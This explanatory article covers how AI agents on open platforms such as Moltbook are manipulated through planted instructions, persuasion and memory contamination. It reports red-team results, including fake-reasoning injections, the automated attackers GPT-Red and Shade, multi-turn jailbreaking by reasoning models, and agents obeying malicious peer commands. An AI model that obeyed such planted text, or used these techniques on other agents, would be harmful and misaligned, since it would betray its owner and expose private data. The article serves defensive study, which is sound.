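# Manipulation of AI systems by other AI systems on open platforms

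## What does it mean for one AI system to manipulate another?

One AI system manipulates another when its text changes what the second system outputs or does in a way that the people relying on the second system would reject if they saw how it happened. The text may be a forum post, a product review, a comment on code or an ordinary web page. Many readers of such text are now agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and can act without a person approving each step. An agent may pass on a false claim to its owner as advice, or carry out a disguised command.

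*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) proposed a separate field for such problems because protecting each agent in isolation does not address threats that arise when agents interact. Under its definition, agents form a multi-agent system when they interact through direct messages or by changing an environment they share. An open platform is a shared environment where agents read text that accounts outside their control can publish. An attacker on such a platform does not need to contact the target or know that it exists.

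### From language model to agent

A language model takes in one stream of text, called its context, and produces a continuation. The context can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, and any document or web page that the surrounding software has fetched. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. The model has only learned this convention, so it can misapply it, for instance when a sentence on a web page looks exactly like one from the user.

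An agent adds a loop, tools, memory and a principal to a model. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The model reads its context and requests a tool, for example to open a page or send an email. The program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again. Memory consists of the current session and files that outlast it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Schroeder de Witt also allows for artificial principals, so several agents may stand between a human and the text that affects them.

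### How an agent on Moltbook reads a post

OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name. It runs on the owner's machine, connects to a language model and takes requests through messaging services. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) explains that the owner configures the agent with a few text files, and that an optional memory file carries notes from one session to the next. Packages of written instructions called skills add abilities.

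Moltbook is a forum for such agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Like Reddit, it has topical groups, called submolts, where agents post, comment and vote. Humans may only watch. In the site's second week, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that some humans appeared to be getting around this rule by posing as AI. By June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which human owners had verified about 207,000.

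An owner signs an agent up for Moltbook by sending it a link to a skill file. The agent follows the file's instructions, registers an account and adds Moltbook to its list of recurring tasks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quoted the original entry, which told agents to fetch instructions from Moltbook's server at intervals of four hours or more and follow them. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, compared archived copies of those instructions and found that the interval changed to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026. OpenClaw's own heartbeat timer also usually defaults to 30 minutes, though its documentation lists one hour for some ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. Owners can choose another interval, and for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*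 (2026), researchers woke their agents every 20 minutes and collected about 400 sessions per agent in a week.

Suppose an account posts that one version of a software library is the safest to install, and several other accounts agree in the comments. When an agent's heartbeat fires, OpenClaw sends the model a short standing prompt in place of a user message, telling it to read and follow its checklist. The checklist directs the agent to Moltbook, where it fetches the platform's current instructions, its notifications and the feed. The post about the library enters the model's context as a tool result, along with its votes and comments. The model may then reply, upvote the post, issue a command to install the library, write a note in a memory file or do nothing. No person has seen the post, and a permissive setup lets the agent act without anyone's approval.

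If the agent finds nothing that its owner needs to know, it ends the run with a fixed acknowledgement, which OpenClaw discards before it reaches the owner. But Zhang and colleagues point out that heartbeats run by default in the same session as the owner's conversation, so text from the forum can still be in the context when the owner next asks a question. Before the software condenses a long session, a model may also choose parts of it to save to long-term memory. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), the agent starts each new session by reading its log for that day and the day before. Days later the owner may ask for the library and get the version from the forum, with no sign of where the advice came from.

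Zhang and colleagues studied a version of OpenClaw from January 2026. A fix that developers proposed in February would remove uneventful heartbeats from the session record but leave the shared session in place. OpenClaw's documentation describes a setting, off by default, that gives each heartbeat a fresh session.

Two kinds of outside text reach the agent on this path: posts, which are material to read, and the platform's instruction file, which the owner has told the agent to obey. Willison worried about the file because whoever controls Moltbook's server, lawfully or after a break-in, can give orders to every connected agent. The two kinds of text do not influence agents equally, and neither do all instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after changes to the platform's files and found that hard limits took effect at once, while agents ignored general advice,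 such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. Text has to be in a model's context to influence it, but plenty of text there has no visible effect.

### Where useful influence ends

Agents on a forum influence one another constantly, and much of this is harmless. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports instruction-like wording in 7,173 of 39,026 posts (18.4%). The count is based on a list of cue words, so it includes helpful tips as well as attacks. One post that Willison admired explained how an agent had gained control of its owner's Android phone, with the owner's help, and linked to a setup guide. Another agent might follow that guide, and its own owner might be pleased with the result.

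Definitions of manipulation come from work on human targets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and the target's autonomy, unlike rational persuasion, which appeals to reasoning and evidence and is open about its goals. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on how an influencer uses concealment and weaknesses of judgement to bypass the target's deliberate scrutiny. An earlier survey, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), found that researchers had not agreed on a definition and that the competing ones depended on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

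These elements need adjusting when the target is software. Covertness normally means that the target does not notice how someone is changing its behaviour. A model may process a planted command in full and even describe it in its log. In that case, the manipulation is hidden from the principal, who never sees the post containing the command. Autonomy also needs adjusting because an agent acts on its principal's authority. The question becomes whether the agent still serves the purpose for which the principal delegated that authority.

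Intent seems the hardest element of manipulation to apply to AI systems, because it appears to require a mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a less demanding definition, under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition covers an agent that plans a false testimonial to gain followers, but not a system that misleads others only as a by-product of doing something else.

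With these adjustments, one AI system manipulates another when two conditions hold. First, its text changes the other's output or actions through deception, disguise or a weakness of the reader, rather than through reasons and evidence relevant to the reader's task. Second, the reader's principal would object on learning how the change happened. In the library example, an agent corrects the reader if it replies that the recommended version has a known flaw and links to the maintainers' notice, and the reader checks the notice and changes its advice. If the reader instead changes its advice because one operator runs twelve accounts that all pretend to have tested the version, that is manipulation, even if the version happens to be sound. An agent that merely repeats a false claim from its memory is spreading an error, and the manipulator, if there is one, is an earlier source of the claim.

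### Instructions, persuasion and contamination

Text can manipulate a reading agent by three routes: planted instructions, persuasion, and contamination of what the model remembers, retrieves or learns.

Planted instructions exploit the fact that a model receives instructions and information in a single stream. An attacker puts a command into material that the agent should treat as information, and the model treats it as a request from someone entitled to make one. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the agent follows the attacker's instruction instead of its principal's, the attacker has hijacked it. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, cites injections on the forum that could get agents to upvote posts or follow accounts.

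Persuasive text can influence a model without giving it a command. It presents an argument, a framing or a social cue, such as the apparent agreement of many others, and the model weighs this as it would any other information. The twelve pretended testers work this way. A filter that searches for commands would miss their posts, and a platform cannot simply block persuasion, because honest arguments influence models in the same way. Zhang and colleagues built a private replica of Moltbook and found that ordinary misinformation, with no injected instruction, was enough to change what agents later did for their users.

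In contamination, false or slanted text enters a source that a model later draws on, such as an agent's memory files, the pages a search tool returns, or the data developers use to train the next model. The original post may be gone by the time the text has an effect. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that attackers can split an instruction into fragments that each look harmless. The agent saves them in its memory and later assembles them into something it can execute.

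Attackers can combine injection with contamination. Tran describes a practice that Microsoft researchers call "AI Recommendation Poisoning", in which an injected instruction is meant to contaminate an assistant so that it favours a certain company from then on.

Other researchers sort the same attacks differently. *LoginTrap* (2026), which covers agents that operate a web browser, groups earlier work by the surface that carries the attack: page text and structure, visual elements such as pop-ups, or the interaction itself, including deceptive design and corrupted stored data. A Google DeepMind paper covered by The Decoder names six "AI agent traps" after their targets: perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics among several agents, and the human supervisor. These schemes help defenders decide where to put checks, but sorting by how the text works is more helpful for deciding what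 would prove that an attack succeeded. The evidence for a planted instruction is an unauthorised action in the log. For persuasion, it is a shift in the model's answers to a fixed question, and for contamination, a difference that persists into a new session.

### Who is behind the text

Manipulative text from an AI model can originate in three ways. A person may decide on the message and use a model to write it, in as many versions as the campaign needs. An agent may manipulate others to achieve a goal its principal set, as when an owner tells it to talk other agents into buying a cryptocurrency token by any means. Or an agent with a legitimate task may choose to manipulate others to complete it, without being asked to. The last two cases can be hard to tell apart, because an owner who writes "get as many followers as you can" has neither requested nor ruled out fake testimonials.

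All three could produce the same post. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the author's instructions and logs. Outsiders have neither on Moltbook, because the configuration files are on the owners' private machines. Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents, says humans can easily tell agents what to post and when. A screenshot of an agent urging others to deceive their owners is therefore weak evidence about what agents do unprompted. Better evidence comes from settings where researchers wrote the instructions and can show that they contained no request for such behavior.

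Blame depends on the same facts. If a person dictated the message, that person is responsible, because the model was only a tool. An owner who set a harmful goal is responsible for it, and the model's developer may share the blame if the model should have refused. If an agent arrived at manipulation by itself, suspicion falls on the model's training and testing, and on whoever let it run unsupervised. The remedies differ too, since a platform can ban an operator's accounts, but that won't remove a tendency shared by every copy of a model. The law is unsettled even when the agent is the one being manipulated. The DeepMind researchers note that if a compromised agent commits a financial crime, it is unclear whether its operator, the model's provider or the website's owner is liable.

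### Influence operations with software as the audience

An influence operation is an organised, usually concealed effort to change what an audience believes or does. In the familiar kind, an operator targets people with fake accounts that post, agree with one another and imitate a popular movement. Such campaigns have depended on human labour or brittle automation to keep posting and replying convincingly. Tran argues that networks of AI agents change the economics of these campaigns, because agents can both produce the messages and receive them.

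An audience of agents reads quickly and at all hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured a median of 55 seconds between a Moltbook post and its first comment, presumably because thousands of agents run on staggered timers and one is always about to check the site. Operators can also easily inflate the audience. Tran reports that the security firm Wiz traced about 1.5 million Moltbook accounts to only 17,000 people. But among agents linked to X accounts, Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost exactly one agent per account. Either ownership is less concentrated among agents that post than among all registered agents, or the owners of the posting agents each hold several X accounts.

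The larger change is that an agent can send an email, move a file or change a setting in the same run in which it reads a false post, while a person who believes the post still has to act on it, usually later and by hand. According to Fortune, Palo Alto Networks used Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak its owner's files because of a post that the owner never saw. An operator may also want only to slant the advice that the agent gives its owner. The message then reaches the owner through an assistant that he or she has reason to trust.

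The number of agents a post reaches is still a poor measure of its influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified how comments on Moltbook relate to posts and found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases. Most replies in a long comment thread would therefore be automatic, so an operator could not treat the thread's length as a sign of success.

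## How can a post take control of the agent that reads it?

A post can take control of an agent through prompt injection. Early work on such attacks assumed that the user typed them directly into the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, instead placed instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, so the attacker needed no direct access to the application. They called this indirect prompt injection. It worked on Bing's chat assistant, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built on GPT-4.

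### Why a model cannot simply separate instructions from data

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. A word such as "send" has the same number in an owner's request and in a stranger's comment. The model calculates its output from all the tokens in its context, so any of them can affect the result. It has to infer from position, markers and wording which text has authority.

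Suppose an owner asks an agent to summarise a forum thread about repotting ferns. Once the agent fetches the thread, its context holds the developer's instructions, the owner's request and a dozen comments labelled as a tool result. One comment says that any assistant summarising the thread should finish with a rhyme about terracotta. The model's training data included many requests for a rhyme, nearly all of them followed by one. It also included examples in which the right response to a command inside a tool result was to ignore it. If the first pattern has the stronger influence in this context, the agent ends its summary with a rhyme. The rhyme is harmless, but the same error could lead an agent with access to email to send a message that its owner never asked for.

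Other kinds of software can separate commands from data more strictly. A database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so if someone types a command into the name field, the database stores it as a name and never runs it. A language model cannot treat the fern comments this way, because they have to influence its output for the summary to be useful.

A rule to ignore every instruction in outside text would not work either, because agents need some of those instructions to do their tasks. Owners often ask agents to install a program using the steps on its web page, and an agent joins Moltbook by following a skill file. Whether an agent should follow an instruction on a page depends on what its owner asked for, so the model must decide case by case.

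Markers make it easier for a model to infer where text came from. The surrounding software can reserve certain tokens for the boundaries between parts of the context and prevent outsiders from entering them. But text inside the boundaries can still imitate text that belongs elsewhere. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a user asked for interviews about a database product, and the search tool returned a file containing a planted passage. The passage was laid out like the model's own reasoning and referred to a supposed system rule about uploading diagnostics. GPT-5.1 obeyed and issued a request to send an internal folder to an outside address. GPT-5.6 noted that the tool output contained strange instructions and ignored them. OpenAI found that attacks with such fake reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest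 GPT-5.6 model.

A developer can warn the model to treat everything in a tool result as untrusted, but the warning is itself text in the context, and the model weighs it against whatever the attacker has written. The attacker may present the instruction as an exception to the warning, or avoid anything that looks like an instruction. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026), a review of attacks on web agents, cites a study of five agents in which planted text that fitted the agent's task succeeded over 80% of the time on a single try. It also describes an attack in which a page presents logging in as a necessary step of the task and leads the agent to the attacker's login page.

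The model's judgement also depends on how the text arrived. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, resists instructions on web pages and in tools better than its predecessor but is weaker against instructions in text that users paste in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar results from the developer's own tests. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, yet was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pasted text is probably harder to resist because it sits inside the user's message, where the model has learned to expect legitimate requests. An owner who copies a forum post into the chat to ask whether it is true may therefore give the post some of the owner's authority.

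### Attacks that a model writes and tests

A model can draft an injection, test it on a copy of the target and use the response to write a better version, whereas a person writing by hand has to guess which wording will work. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes this process for an email meant to make an assistant disclose private information. The attack succeeds if the assistant discloses the information and fails if it only summarises the email. An optimisation program uses the responses to generate further versions. Google DeepMind (2025) continuously runs attacks of this kind against its Gemini models and credits them with much of Gemini 2.5's improved resistance.

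An attacker on an open platform can build a reasonably close copy of many targets, because OpenClaw is open source and anyone can pay to use the commercial models behind many agents. The copy would lack the owner's private configuration files, and the attacker may not know which model a given agent runs on.

OpenAI trained its model GPT-Red to attack a varied set of defending models. Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as part of a file, a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for making a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. Training it took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. OpenAI keeps the model internal.

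To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the test environments from a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?*, which the security company Gray Swan wrote with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the human competitors found one in 13%. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, so it was not just repeating attacks memorised in training.

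OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulated version, where it could see which tools the agent called after each attempt. It then used what it had learned on the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. An outsider would have had to build the simulation, and OpenAI's closely matched the real system. Still, the result shows that an attacker can make its failed attempts in a simulation and use only the finished attack on the target.

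Special training seems to matter for this skill. In OpenAI's test on ten new scenarios involving a coding agent, GPT-Red obtained sensitive data in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to act as an attacker, and it used fewer tokens.

The attacker may not need an exact copy of the target's model. Gray Swan trains its automated attacker, Shade, on earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on newer ones. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 also describes browser attacks that testers developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and that still succeed on more recent models when the extra safeguards are off. This matters on a forum because one post may reach agents that run on many models.

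Some attacks are conversations. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, a 2025 paper by Hagendorff and colleagues, reasoning models tried to talk other models into breaking their developers' safety rules, which is called jailbreaking. Unlike an injection, a jailbreak targets the limits on what a model will do for anyone. According to a later version of the 2024 survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, the attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They held conversations over several turns with little or no human involvement and reached an overall success rate of 97.14%. That rate doesn't show how much the individual targets differed, and all four attackers are now old. The method would suit a comment thread, where one agent can answer another's refusal with a new approach.

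Hagendorff and colleagues call the wider pattern "alignment regression", because models that reason better also become better at undermining other models' safety training. The survey also describes another route, "investigator agents", which are trained by reinforcement learning to produce inputs that cause a chosen behaviour in a target model. Investigators with only a billion parameters, tiny by current standards, have jailbroken much larger models. So an attacker without a leading laboratory's budget can still automate part of the work.

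### Do agents trust other agents more?

A message from another agent reaches a model as text, just as a web page does, but the model may give the message more weight. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested this with an agent that could run commands on a computer. Another agent in the same system asked it to run a malicious command, and every model in the study ran it, without any injection or jailbreak. The study kept the agent's structure the same across its attacks to isolate the effect of trust between agents.

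The setting partly explains the 100% result. In a system of cooperating agents, each agent does work that the others pass to it, and a peer's request is usually legitimate. An agent has no such reason to trust an unknown account on Moltbook. *The Long Con on the Web* describes a related attack that also depends on an insider. A compromised agent within a group passes a disguised malicious link to the others, which trust the connection it came through.

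Evidence from a simpler setting points the other way. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) had models play trust games, in which a player decides how much money to send to a partner who may return some of it. Most models sent more when told that the partner was human than when told it was another model. When instructed to change how much they trusted their partners, most models could lower their trust, but only a few, such as GPT-4, could also raise it. These models are now several generations old, and sending money in a game is very different from running a stranger's command.

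An agent may also trust a post because of its author's reputation. *The Long Con on the Web* points out that earlier research measured trust through games, relationships between agents, feedback from tools or the models' own statements. None of these shows whether a website can earn an agent's trust by giving real help and then exploit it. The same question applies to an account that has posted useful code for weeks. Greater capability may not protect an agent. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) cites work on games of hidden identity, such as Werewolf, in which larger models were better at deceiving others but also easier to deceive.

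The evidence for current models is indirect. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 also covers Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 is readier than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. Mythos 5.1 also grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, which no Claude model since Opus 4.7 had done. Both findings suggest that a claimed identity can still affect a model's judgement, though neither test involved a peer agent giving orders. Anthropic acknowledges that its automated audit has relatively thin coverage of multi-agent situations. The claim that models obey other agents more than web pages is therefore well supported only for models from 2025, in systems where the other agent had a recognised role.

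### Success rates in late 2026

An attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

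The card for Fable 5.1 gives some of the most detailed recent figures. Its main outside test is a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose the attacks from its public competitions because they worked on several models. The card also reports tests with the browser attacks from Opus 4.7 and with Shade, which adapts its attacks to the target. The table shows results without safeguards specific to prompt injection, though rival models may have had them switched on.

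| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 24% to 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Browser attacks | 10 | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios |
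| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, computer use | 200 | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding (older attacker) | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Shade, coding (stronger attacker) | 200 | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios |

The same model can look almost immune to one attacker and badly exposed to another. Gray Swan trained the stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and optimised it on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this setup highly permissive, because real attackers rarely know the target so well and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. A model's score can also get worse because the benchmark has changed. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier edition of the Gray Swan benchmark. The rate in the newer card is 4.8%, measured after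 Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks.

The high coding figure for Fable 5.1 has another cause. Anthropic's software passes requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result somewhat overstates Fable 5.1's resistance, since the software had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous. An owner who chose Fable 5.1 would still have been exposed to the weaker model's mistakes.

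Extra safeguards lower these rates. When software inspected tool results for injections, the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts on Fable 5.1, though at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's full set of browsing safeguards, none of the browser attacks worked.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved most clearly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% over 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Shade succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1, although the tests were probably not identical. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

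OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but that figure averages single attempts, and OpenAI had trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the GPT-5.6 system card lists Sol's score as 1.000 against injections that arrive through connected services and 0.910 against those that arrive through function calls, which agents use to operate tools. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about 9% of the function-call attacks succeeded. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

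PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on long office tasks, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, among them Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor works in AI security, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem persists.

Ordinary attackers may succeed much less often than these tests suggest. Willison (2026) described a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing credentials or running commands on the basis of an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. The same model had often failed in tests where it operated a screen, so the challenge shows only that this agent, with these rules, could withstand emails from people who probably had no copy of the agent to practise on.

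### Resistance in a market of agents

Microsoft tested prompt injection in a setting closer to an open platform. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents, and neither side has full information about the other. Some businesses tried to win customers with prompt injection, fake credentials or psychological persuasion, in markets with more and less competition. Microsoft compared how much each tactic distorted market outcomes and how different models responded.

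In the market, the injected text came from a seller, and an agent cannot shop without reading what sellers write. It therefore cannot avoid the attack by refusing to read untrusted text. The same is true of an agent that visits a forum for advice.

Larger models are not always safer than small ones. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the low-cost Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It remained weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a screen. When the stronger version of Shade attacked coding agents that had no injection safeguards, it succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 90.93% on the more capable Opus 5, with both models reasoning before they answered. Training against injections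 appears to matter at least as much as general ability, so an owner cannot infer an agent's resistance from how well it does its ordinary work.

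## Can one model sway another by argument or example?

Models sway one another, and in experiments so far, example has worked more reliably than argument. Persuasive messages have shifted the positions small or older models state when researchers question them. But when scripted colleagues urged a newer model to break a rule, it broke the rule less often than before. When the colleagues broke the rule themselves, the model nearly always broke it too.

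### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers can only infer what a model believes from its answers to questions, so a belief in this research is a measured tendency to answer a question in a particular way. The answer depends on the whole context, including the wording of the question and any character the model is told to play. A model may support a carbon tax when it has no role but oppose it when playing a conservative farmer.

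*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were asked whether they would go to war for a belief, their answers depended on how the question was worded. One version probably triggered the models' safety training, which led them to answer that they were AI systems without human feelings. But when the researchers put the same questions to a model nine times in the same situation, its replies varied only modestly.

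To follow a position over time, researchers use a belief probe, a fixed question that they repeat at intervals. The one in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives the model a statement and seven lettered options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Before a model produces a letter, it assigns a probability to each one. The probe combines these probabilities into a single score between 0 and 1:

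b = Σ p_k (k − 1) / 6, summed over k = 1 to 7

Here p_k is the probability of option k, so full disagreement scores 0, neutrality 0.5 and full agreement 1. Suppose a model gives 10% to "neutral", 30% to "lean to agree", 40% to "somewhat agree" and 20% to "strongly agree". Its score is 0.10 × 3/6 + 0.30 × 4/6 + 0.40 × 5/6 + 0.20 × 6/6, or about 0.78. After it reads a few posts, ten percentage points move from "lean to agree" to "strongly agree", and the score rises to about 0.82. The most likely answer is still "somewhat agree", so a researcher who recorded only the chosen letter would miss the change.

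A single score can also hide how a model's answers are distributed. A model split evenly between the two extremes scores 0.5, as does a model that is certain to answer "neutral". A change in the score does not show that an agent would act differently, so its behavior has to be tested separately.

### One model talking to another

Seckin and colleagues tested persuasion in one-on-one conversations between two models, an influencer and a target. Both ran on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They created 3,309 targets, each playing a person whose age, job, religion, politics and other traits came from one respondent to the 2024 US General Social Survey.

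The influencer first chatted with the target until it identified a belief that mattered to the character, such as that satisfying jobs make a big difference to well-being. The target also chose one statement as least important to it from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A 30-turn conversation followed. In the "resonance" condition, the influencer pushed the target towards a more extreme version of its existing belief. In the "persuasion" condition, it tried to get the target to take an extreme view on the trivial statement. In the control conversations, the influencer discussed the same beliefs neutrally.

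Every five turns, the researchers questioned the target outside the conversation, so the questions could not affect later turns. They asked how important the belief was and how warmly the target felt towards its supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money a month and how many hours a week it would give to the belief, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war.

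Both kinds of pressure raised all six measures compared with the controls. Support for violent protest at first fell in both the persuasion condition and its control, and persuasion produced a small but statistically significant increase only after about ten turns. Resonance had a larger effect than persuasion on every measure, and the gap widened as the conversation went on. The researchers also compared seven tactics for strengthening an existing belief, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All of them worked, mostly within the first few turns, but none was best on every measure.

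The influencer's instructions included extreme answers to some of the questions the target was asked: it would pay $10,000 a month, spend 80 hours a week on the belief and rate its supporters 100 out of 100. The target could have been only copying these answers, so Seckin and colleagues also asked it about two other beliefs. Its answers about a related belief became more extreme along with the original one, while its answers about the trivial statement stayed low and fairly stable, which shows that it was not simply giving higher numbers to every question. But it could still have been playing a character, since a model that is good at this would also keep the character's related opinions consistent.

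The role-play is the study's main limitation. The targets had instructions to respond like real people, and a story about a person who talks to a fanatic for 30 turns often ends with that person more extreme. The targets could not actually give money or join a war, so even the questions about behaviour measured only what they said. The researchers found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B, another small open model, and the pattern remained after they removed answers in which the target pointed out that it was an AI. They did not test a leading model, or an agent doing a job without playing a character.

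Seckin and colleagues think personalised agents, which reflect their owners' opinions and preferences, are most at risk. Someone who knows what such an agent already favours can amplify that preference instead of arguing against it. On a forum, the agent's earlier posts would reveal its preferences.

A message can also sway a model for reasons unrelated to its argument. In a 2025 study in PNAS, Laurito and colleagues had models choose between items using descriptions written by people or by other models. The models tended to favour the items described by models. An agent comparing offers on a marketplace could therefore lean towards a seller who used a model to write the listing, even if nobody intended to manipulate the agent.

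The relative status of the two models can matter as well. *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026) reports on simulated conversations in which lower-status agents were more likely to follow harmful requests. An attacker might exploit this by posing as the target model's superior.

### Persuasion in a network

An agent on a forum reads many authors at once, and some of them repeat what others have written. *Belief Cascades* examined this situation in 4,400 simulated runs. In each run, copies of one model in a network read and responded to one another's posts over ten rounds. The runs covered every combination of five networks, 55 policy statements, four models and two settings, with each combination run twice.

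The networks had between 18 and 42 members and copied the pattern of who followed whom in real Twitter groups. The statements covered 11 topics, from gun control to raising children. In one setting, a single persuader argued for the statement from the most-followed position in the network. In the other, a second persuader argued against it. The remaining agents were not told to persuade anyone. They saw a feed of up to ten posts with replies, and could post, comment, like, repost, follow or do nothing. After each round, the researchers ran the belief probe on every agent except the persuaders, whose positions were fixed.

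#### Dense and sparse networks

One of the five networks was much denser than the others, with about 65% of all possible links compared with 10% to 26%. With one persuader, density seemed to protect the agents. Depending on the model, 22% to 52% of agents in the dense network rose by at least 0.10 on the probe, compared with 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. With two persuaders, the pattern reversed, and 49% to 68% of agents in the dense network moved towards the statement, compared with 37% to 55% in the others.

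*Belief Cascades* attributes the first result to messages from peers, which outweigh a lone persuader's when all the agents hear one another. When the persuader has an opponent, the same connections reinforce whichever side takes the lead. But the study's design suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the first result. Each agent's starting position depended on how closely the network connected it to the persuader, so nearly all the agents in the dense network started out somewhat or strongly agreeing, and an agent that starts at 0.9 can hardly rise by another 0.10. The study also had only one dense network, so some other feature of that network could be responsible.

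#### What a second persuader changes

The researchers first measured each model's default position on every statement, with no character, feed or network. Under a single persuader, the average agent moved from this default towards the persuader's position. When two persuaders competed, agents ended much closer to the default. An operator who faces opposition may therefore do best by promoting a claim the model already tends to accept.

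Competing persuaders also made agents' positions less stable. Among agents running on GPT-4o, 57.8% started near neutral and then changed direction at least twice, about three times the share under a single persuader. The share that ended up opposed to the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%. So a rebuttal does more than cancel the original message, and an agent's answer may depend on when its owner asks.

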